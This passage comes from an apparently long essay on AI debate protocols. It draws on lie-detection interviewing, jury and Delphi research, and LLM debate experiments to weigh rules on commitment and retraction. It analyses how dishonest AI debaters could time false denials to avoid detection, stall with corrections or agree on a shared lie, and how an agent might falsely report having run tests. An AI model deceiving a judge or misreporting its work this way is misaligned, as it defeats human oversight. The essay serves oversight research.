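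Vrij and colleagues' 2022 review gives an example of gradual disclosure. The interviewer first mentions having information that the suspect recently visited the central station. Later, the interviewer reveals that a security camera recorded the suspect taking a package from a deposit box there at a particular time. A guilty suspect may admit the visit but not mention the package, then have to change the story when the interviewer discloses the footage.

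This approach works because suspects can revise their accounts and the interviewer tracks the changes. An AI protocol would keep this source of information if it allowed retractions and showed the judge both versions, but not if it banned all retractions.

### The lunch that never happened

Questions can also test a prepared story when the interviewer has no evidence. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment with pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Half the pairs had. The others were lying, and all of them had time to prepare. An interviewer then questioned each person separately.

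The interviewer first asked questions anybody would expect, such as what the two had done in the restaurant. Comparing the partners' answers to these questions separated liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. The interviewer then asked where the nearest other diners had been sitting and who had finished eating first, and had each person sketch the room. Lying partners' sketches and answers about the layout matched each other's less well than truthful partners' did. Using these differences, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

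That figure comes from measuring how well the answers matched, and an interviewer may not do as well in conversation. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested this with 120 students. Half did a task that involved collecting boxes from another building on campus, and half pretended they had. Ten doctoral students interviewed them and judged who was lying. Another 111 people read transcripts of some of the interviews and also judged who was lying.

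| Type of question | Interviewers' accuracy | Transcript readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 48% | 52% |
| Unexpected, about planning the task | 50% | 58% |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 65% | 68% |

Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unexpected questions seem to help only people who study the answers afterwards, because the interviewers never did significantly better than guessing. But on questions about places and times, interviewers and readers were almost equally accurate. Only the readers' result was significant, possibly because they made 222 judgements and the interviewers made only 40.

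The type of question matters, though. Unexpected questions about places and times raised the share of liars whom interviewers caught from 20% to 55%, without lowering the share of truth-tellers they believed. Unexpected questions about planning were easier for liars to answer, perhaps because they could describe plausible thoughts without having done anything. Truth-tellers and liars both found these two kinds of question more demanding than expected ones, by about the same amount, which contradicts the theory that unexpected questions burden only liars.

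The restaurant experiment suggests that a judge should ask about central matters that an AI debater's written opening leaves out. Two copies of the debater could answer separately, as the lunch partners did. But copies of one model may invent the same false detail, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of honesty than agreement between two people.

### Earlier statements in court

Lawyers use a similar order of questioning when a witness has changed their story. Suppose the caretaker of the flooded warehouse testifies that she checked the pipes that evening, but a week after the flood she had told the insurer that she had been at home. The insurer's lawyer first gets her to repeat that she checked the pipes, then asks her to confirm that she spoke to the insurer, and only then reads out what she said. She gets a chance to explain the conflict.

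When a witness contradicts an earlier statement, a lawyer can use the conflict to challenge her credibility, which is called impeachment by a prior inconsistent statement. The conflict shows that at least one of her versions is wrong, though not which one. This technique works best on witnesses who have forgotten what they said. An AI debater can usually reread its opening before every answer, so a judge who checks only for conflicts between the opening and the answers will mostly catch careless debaters.

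English civil courts use written statements much more. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, a witness's signed statement normally replaces the answers they would have given to their own side's questions, so the other side's lawyer can begin cross-examining almost immediately. Written statements save time and let both sides see the evidence before the trial, which may encourage them to settle.

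Written witness statements lack much of the surprise that police interviewers rely on, because each side normally has to disclose relevant documents before the witnesses sign. A dishonest witness can therefore fit the story to those documents.

Lawyers can also shape the statements. Gatehouse Chambers' *A new approach to witness statements in the Business and Property Courts* (2021) quotes an official working group's complaint about "over-long, over-lawyered" statements. A lawyer who drafts a statement may make the witness sound more certain than they are or turn their recollection into an argument for the client.

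The reform that followed, Practice Direction 57AC, applies to trial statements signed since 6 April 2021. According to the text published by the Ministry of Justice, witnesses should use their own words where practicable and may not argue the case or comment on other evidence. Lawyers should interview them with open questions and avoid leading questions on important disputed matters. Lawyers should also prepare the statement in as few drafts as practicable, because repeated revision may corrupt the witness's memory.

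Witnesses must list the documents they consulted, and they should say how well they remember important disputed facts. Lawyers must certify that the statement follows the rules. If it doesn't, the court can strike it out, order a new draft, impose costs, or make the witness give the evidence orally.

AI debaters' openings can be even more heavily edited than these statements. Khan and colleagues' debates, for example, used 16 drafts per speech. A limit on drafts would reduce this polishing, but it would also give an honest debater fewer chances to correct mistakes. If a debater also had to list every document it had read before writing its opening, the judge would know which evidence might still surprise the debater.

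### Honest people contradict the evidence too

Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, consider strategic use of evidence the most promising method for human interviewers. But they warn that innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence, so a contradiction calls for further investigation but doesn't prove guilt. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* adds that interviewers can unknowingly present a suspect with an eyewitness's mistake, which an honest suspect would have to contradict.

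Changes between one account and the next are even harder to interpret. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, explain that liars deliberately repeat the same story, so inconsistency across ordinary interviews does not indicate lying. One widely used method of assessing statements counts unprompted corrections as a sign of truth, on the theory that liars avoid them for fear of looking suspicious.

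When few suspects are guilty, most of the people the trained interviewers accuse could be innocent. Suppose their results held for 100 suspects, 10 of whom were guilty. They would catch about 9 of the guilty and wrongly accuse about 13 of the innocent.

Debate makes this easier if the judge knows that exactly one debater is defending a wrong answer, because the judge only has to decide which one. If the 2014 estimate of *d* = 1.06 carried over to debaters, and consistency followed a bell curve among both honest and dishonest debaters, the dishonest debater would be the less consistent one about 77% of the time. A judge who relied on consistency alone would then be wrong in nearly a quarter of debates.

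### When could a judge surprise an AI debater?

Strategic use of evidence works only if the questioner has evidence the speaker doesn't expect, and in most debate experiments the judge has none. In the debates about short stories, the dishonest debater already has every passage its opponent could quote, so it can write an opening that fits them all.

The method suits questions about what an AI system has done. Suppose an AI agent writes a program and says in its opening statement that it ran every test and they all passed. The computer kept a log of the agent's commands, which the agent cannot read. The judge asks which tests it ran, in what order and with what results, and only then shows it the log. If the agent never ran some of the tests, it has had several chances to say so. A developer could also keep a few tests secret and, before running them, ask the agent how the program would handle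 those cases.

The judge doesn't need to have the evidence in advance. In the Reno example, the judge looks up San Francisco's longitude only after the dishonest debater has said it is about the same as Los Angeles's. The debater may know the true longitudes, but when it writes its opening, it can't tell which fact the judge will check. An unpredictable check can therefore serve the same purpose as hidden evidence, as long as the debater has to answer first and can't take the answer back unnoticed.

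Training makes surprise harder to maintain. Suppose a debater loses *L* if the judge disproves its denial and *A* if it admits an awkward fact. If *p* is the chance that the judge can disprove the denial, then denying is the better choice when

*pL* < *A*.

If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the penalty for admitting the fact, the debater should deny it only when *p* is below 10%. A suspect in a police interview has to guess *p*, and guilty suspects in the experiments often guessed too low. A model can learn *p* over thousands of training debates and stop denying facts that the judge is likely to check.

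The judge would then catch fewer contradictions, but would also hear fewer false denials. The remaining lies would fit all the evidence. A thief in the shop experiment could have admitted visiting the shop and touching the briefcase, and lied only about taking the money. Neither the witnesses nor the fingerprints would have contradicted that story, and an innocent suspect could have truthfully told the same one.

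## Do people and models dig in once they have committed?

A suspect who has told the police one story has an obvious reason to stick to it, but people also stick to what they have written when nobody would hold a change against them. This can stop a group that disagrees with them from changing their judgement, whether that judgement is good or bad.

Which effect is larger depends on how good the first judgement was. Suppose someone's first judgement is right with probability *p*. During discussion, they abandon a right judgement with probability *s* and correct a wrong one with probability *r*. Their accuracy afterwards is

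*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose people start out right with probability *p*, and discussion leads them to abandon a right answer with probability *s* and correct a wrong one with probability *r*. Someone who never changes stays at *p*, so holding people to their first judgement helps only if *ps* > (1 − *p*)*r*. With *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, discussion lowers the accuracy of people who start at 80% to 78%, but raises the accuracy of people who start at 60% to 66%.

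A debater rewarded for winning will defend its side even if it thinks that side is wrong. Digging in matters more for honest debaters that find a mistake in their own opening, debaters that choose their own side, and judges who record a view before the debate.

### Writing an answer down before hearing the others

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested how well writing down an answer helps people resist a group's influence. Students did a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which they said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on 24 of the 36 judgements, the other three participants in each student's group all gave the same wrong answer, two of them before the student's turn.

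In the face-to-face version, the other participants were actors. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Some students first wrote down their own answer, either on a pad they wiped after each judgement, on an unsigned sheet they later threw away, or on a signed sheet they had to hand in. The table shows how many times out of 24 the average student went along with the wrong answer.

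| | Nothing written | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Face to face | 7.08 | Not tested | 1.67 | 2.52 |

Writing on an unsigned sheet cut these errors by about three quarters. Signing the sheet and handing it in did not reduce them further, although with only about a dozen students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students treated any permanent record as something others might see. Students who wrote on the pad knew that nobody else would ever read it, and they still made fewer errors, although the reduction was smaller.

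In another anonymous version, the students wrote nothing down, but the researchers offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as without the prize, and seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. People can evidently become less willing to contradict a group when they share a goal with it.

The lines were easy to judge. Asch's students made fewer than one error each, on average, when they judged alone, so *p* was close to 1. Commitment could therefore only help them, as it could only help the honest player in the digit experiment, who always knew the right digit. If the students had written down wrong answers and the group had been right, commitment might have kept them from switching to the right answers.

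### Early votes in the jury room

For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a three-hour film of a murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve, recruited from real jury pools in Massachusetts. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defense. Before deliberating, each of the 828 jurors privately wrote down their preferred verdict.

The juries still moved away from these written preferences. In the counts reproduced in Saltzburg's *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985), only about a quarter of jurors initially preferred second-degree murder, yet 39 of the 69 juries returned that verdict. According to Moss's *Book Review* (1984), more than 30% of the juries that had to be unanimous reached a different verdict from the one eight of their members had supported earlier.

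A third of the juries needed all twelve votes, a third needed ten, and a third needed eight. Early preferences mattered more when the jury could outvote a minority. Among juries that began with at least four jurors in favor of first-degree murder, four of the eleven that could outvote a minority returned that verdict, and none of the five that needed unanimity did. Hastie and colleagues considered first-degree murder a clear mistake, but Saltzburg argues that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four verdicts on this evidence. If so, the study shows how much juries move from their early preferences but not whether they move towards the truth.

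Juries also differed in when they first voted as a group. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that 28% of Hastie and colleagues' juries voted at once and then argued over verdicts, 35% went through the evidence before voting, and 38% mixed the two. Juries that voted first tended to split into camps. *Why Do Juries Hang*, a study of real trials, found that members of deadlocked juries remembered taking their first vote earlier than other jurors did. But these juries chose when to vote, and a jury that is already split may vote early because of the split.

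Kameda (1991) avoided this problem by assigning juries a style. According to Devine and colleagues, the style changed verdicts in a civil case, but in opposite directions depending on whether the law required both of two conditions or only one.

The order of voting has a clearer effect. In a 1988 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, Davis and colleagues set up evenly divided mock juries. They acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors favoring acquittal voted first, 61% when those favoring conviction voted first, and 69% when everyone voted simultaneously. A juror who voted right after three opponents was much more likely to switch. Voting simultaneously protected jurors from this pressure, and simultaneous openings would protect debaters in the same way.

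People also hold out better when they have an ally. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) gave a death-penalty case to six-person mock juries that were split four to two on it. Half the juries first met in groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group. These juries usually deadlocked and never chose the death penalty, while juries that met as six from the start usually chose it.

A large early majority does not always decide the verdict. *Hung Juries* reports that juries acquitted in more than 12% of real trials in which a large majority had first voted to convict.

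### Facts that only one person knows

Early preferences do more damage when each member of a group knows something the others don't. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Anna has six points in her favor and Ben has four. All three know Ben's four points, but each knows only two of Anna's, and no two know the same ones. Everyone starts out preferring Ben, and they can see that Anna is better only by pooling their facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

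Stasser and Titus introduced hidden-profile experiments in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a candidate for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts in that candidate's favor were scattered among the members, fewer than a quarter did. The members mostly discussed what they all already knew. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when its advantages were scattered among members.

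In 2003, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt showed that people often keep a wrong first preference even after they have received all the information, because they give more weight to facts that support it. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people pay less attention to the facts in a discussion if they learn the other group members' preferences first.

AI debate reduces the problem of omissions in an opening, because the opponent gains by pointing them out. It does nothing to stop judges from holding on to their own early views. A judge who has recorded a view may still give too little weight to the decisive fact when it arrives, and judges on a panel who start by announcing their votes may stop listening to each other's reasons. The debaters' openings should therefore contain facts the judge can check, not just a conclusion.

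### Writing first and changing freely

The best-known method of writing before discussion is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting in the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. Each expert writes an estimate without consulting the others.
2. A coordinator summarises the estimates, often with reasons, and sends everyone the summary without names.
3. Each expert may revise the estimate.
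4. The process repeats until the estimates settle, and the coordinator usually takes their average or median.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted how often Delphi had done better than other methods. It was more accurate than averaging people's independent estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that it is better than other structured methods, such as having people write ideas silently, discuss them in turn and then vote in private.

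These results support written openings, but not binding ones. Delphi's experts may change anything they wrote, and nobody learns who changed. Hiding who holds which view is meant to keep *s* low while leaving *r* high. Part of the method's success may come from averaging, which cancels out errors in numerical forecasts but doesn't help a judge who has to choose between two answers.

### Both debaters expect to win

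Language models have no reputation to protect as people do, but they can still stick to a position they have taken. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, then gave a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately gave a numerical estimate of its chance of winning.

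Only one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances should add up to about 100%. After the openings, debaters gave themselves a 72.9% chance of winning on average. After the final speeches, when both sides had read most of the same transcript, the average had risen to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance.

Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers explicitly told the models that they had a 50% chance of winning, their average confidence started at exactly 50% but still rose to 57.1%.

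Prasad and Nguyen's experiment suggests that models like these would rarely withdraw a claim voluntarily, because they would seldom think they needed to. It does not show that writing an argument makes a model believe it. The models gave their first estimate only after writing their openings, so Prasad and Nguyen had no earlier one to compare it with. The models also estimated their chance of winning, not of being right, and all of them had to argue an assigned side.

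### Stubborn in one format and compliant in another

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) showed that the same model can look stubborn or compliant depending on who speaks first. Pairs of models discussed who was to blame in 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one format, both models gave a verdict at the same time, read each other's reasons and judged again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

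When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its discussions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of discussions. But when GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude, it agreed straight away nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when the two answered independently.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated the two tendencies with a statistical model. In simplified form, the log-odds that a model chooses verdict *v* are

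baseline + α · (1 if it chose *v* last round) + γ · (number of others who have chosen *v* this round),

where α measures stubbornness and γ measures conformity to whoever has just spoken. The table gives e^α and e^γ, the factors by which each one multiplies the odds.

| Model | Having chosen the verdict last round | One other model having just chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
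| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 followed others before it had given a verdict and stuck to its verdict once it had, much like the students judging lines. If a model like this wrote its opening at the same time as the other debaters, it would keep an independent view that it would lose by reading theirs first, but that view would then be hard to change. Claude behaved quite differently, so a protocol that suits one model may not suit another. The three models tested are also now well behind the best models.

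The models also changed their verdicts less often when asked to focus on convincing their opponent, and more often when asked to value agreement as much as correctness. The additional changes did not bring them closer to agreement, because they often switched to a verdict that still differed from the other model's. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so none of these changes counts as an improvement or a mistake.

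In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles, which have right answers. In each puzzle, several characters make statements, and the solver must work out who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. Three models each wrote down a solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers.

With four characters, the share of puzzles that the group solved rose from 17% to 69%. GPT-5, a stronger model, broke ties in the final vote and may have contributed to this, but the models' individual solutions also improved, from 35% to 77% correct. Writing down a solution did not prevent the models from changing it.

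Models changed their answers much less when most of the group was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped a wrong majority 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. Models in a minority of one also kept right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Wu and colleagues see this as a bias towards the model's first position, but a model with no such bias should show the same pattern, because right answers are easier to defend.

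The groups did better when they started without a clear majority, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate the first answers were. Experiments on hidden profiles have also found that people share more information and make better decisions when they disagree at the start. Debate guarantees this kind of disagreement if the debaters begin with different answers.

### Letting the debaters agree

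In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented a protocol that drops the commitment to an answer altogether. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they go through these steps for up to five turns:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ.
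2. Each updates its confidence in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The discussion ends as soon as they agree.

A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. Jiang and colleagues compared this setup with a debate in which neither model could change its answer. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly.

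| What the judge received | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The collaborative protocol beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. But commitment was not the only difference, because the collaborating models could switch answers and also shared the goal of finding the truth and were told to look for the crux. A debate with the same instructions but fixed answers would show how much the freedom to switch contributed.

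The judge also rarely had to choose between answers, because the two models reached agreement in about 98% of the discussions. It accepted their shared answer in all but two of those. On more than a third of the questions, the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge had no warning. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly better than the protocol's average.

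The models' willingness to switch was not always a sign of good judgement. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, from which we can work out *s* and *r*:

| Model | Gave up a right answer (*s*) | Gave up a wrong answer (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

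GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions provided almost no information. Kimi's concessions were much more informative. The gain over debate was 21.3 points for the GLM–Kimi pair, but only 4.3 for the GPT-4o–Claude pair.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that collaboration beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably accurate. They measure this accuracy by β, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, and show that a model's chance of choosing wrongly is at most 4β. Once β reaches 0.25, the score of a model that always reports 50%, this bound is 100% or more and therefore uninformative. Averaging the scores in their results, weighted by how often each kind of move occurred, gives a β of about 0.24 to 0.27 for the four models. The experiment gives the collaborative protocol some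 support, but these models barely meet the theorem's condition, if at all.

With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate led by about three points. The protocol also assumes that both models are trying to be honest. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate is equally vulnerable to dishonest models, but debate at least gives an honest opponent a reason to keep objecting. Two dishonest models that are free to agree might settle on the same lie. None of the models had been trained under either protocol, so it is unclear how they would learn to use the freedom to switch.

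### Rules for taking something back

Philosophers have worked out rules for arguments between people that fall between banning all changes of position and allowing any change. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin called a speaker's set of commitments a *commitment store*. In one of his systems, a claim enters the speaker's store, and also the listener's unless the listener objects or asks for a reason at the next turn. Silence therefore counts as agreement, as it does in policy debate.

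A speaker's store of commitments may contain contradictions, and if it does, the other side can demand that the speaker resolve them. In an AI debate, a judge can do the same by pointing to two statements in a debater's opening that cannot both be true and asking which one the debater still stands by.

Walton and Krabbe describe two kinds of dialogue in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). In a permissive dialogue, speakers can take back most of what they have said, as long as they deal with the consequences. In a rigorous one, they cannot take back a concession, and each reply has to address the previous move. Walton and Krabbe also allow a permissive dialogue to include a rigorous stretch that settles one point. An AI protocol could copy this by letting debaters correct their openings until the judge asks about a passage, then holding them to that passage until the judge has checked it.

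### An honest debater finds its own mistake

Suppose the question is again how many primes there are up to 1,000. The honest debater gives the right total, 168, and divides it among four equal ranges:

| Range | Honest debater's opening | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 54 | 53 |
| 251–500 | 41 | 42 |
| 501–750 | 37 | 37 |
| 751–1,000 | 36 | 36 |

It has put the prime 251 in the wrong range. The dishonest debater claims 170 primes and has the first two ranges right, but has added one prime to each of the others.

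If the rules forbid changes, the honest debater loses once its opponent challenges the 54, because that figure is false. It loses even though its answer is right and the mistake doesn't affect the total.

If debaters can change their figures without penalty, the honest debater can correct 54 and 41 to 53 and 42, which makes every figure in its opening true. But the dishonest debater can also keep moving its surplus primes from one range to another until the debate runs out of time.

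Now suppose each debater may make two corrections. With each correction, it must list every figure that changes, and its opponent may then redirect the challenge to any of them. The honest debater needs only one correction. The dishonest debater can't repair its opening without giving up the 170, so its corrections only delay the result. As in the earlier prime-counting debate, settling a challenge takes about ten splits. Each correction can force the opponent to start again at most once, so exposing the lie takes up to about thirty splits instead of ten.

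| Rule | Honest debater with one slip | Dishonest debater claiming 170 |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | Loses if the opponent finds the slip | Loses within about 10 splits |
| Two corrections | Corrects it and wins | Loses within about 30 splits |
| Unlimited corrections | Corrects it and wins | Can prolong the debate indefinitely |

Debaters with longer openings should be allowed more corrections, because a fixed limit would penalize them for being thorough. If an honest debater makes 50 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a slip, it will make more than two slips about 8% of the time. With 200 claims, it would do so about three-quarters of the time.

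The example also works because the figures have to add up. In an argument about evidence, a dishonest debater might replace a refuted reason with a true but misleading one, leaving nothing false in its opening. Allowing debaters to correct the reasons they have filed, but not to add new ones, would prevent most of this.

A penalty for corrections could replace the fixed limit. A debater that notices its own mistake can report it or stay silent. If its opponent would find the mistake half the time, the penalty for reporting it early must be less than half the penalty for correcting it after a challenge, or the debater will do better by staying silent. Overconfident debaters may also underestimate the risk of being caught, so perhaps early corrections should carry no penalty.

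Giving up the answer itself is a bigger step, and it can make sense only for a debater that chose its answer, since one assigned a false answer knows from the start that it is false. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and conceding scores −0.5. A debater whose chance of winning is *w* expects 2*w* − 1 if it continues, so it should concede when *w* is below 25%. Debaters like Prasad and Nguyen's, who on average put their chance of winning at 83% by the end, would hardly ever concede. Training on real verdicts might teach debaters their true chances, but those are chances of persuading the judge, so an honest debater facing a more persuasive liar would learn to concede even when it was right.
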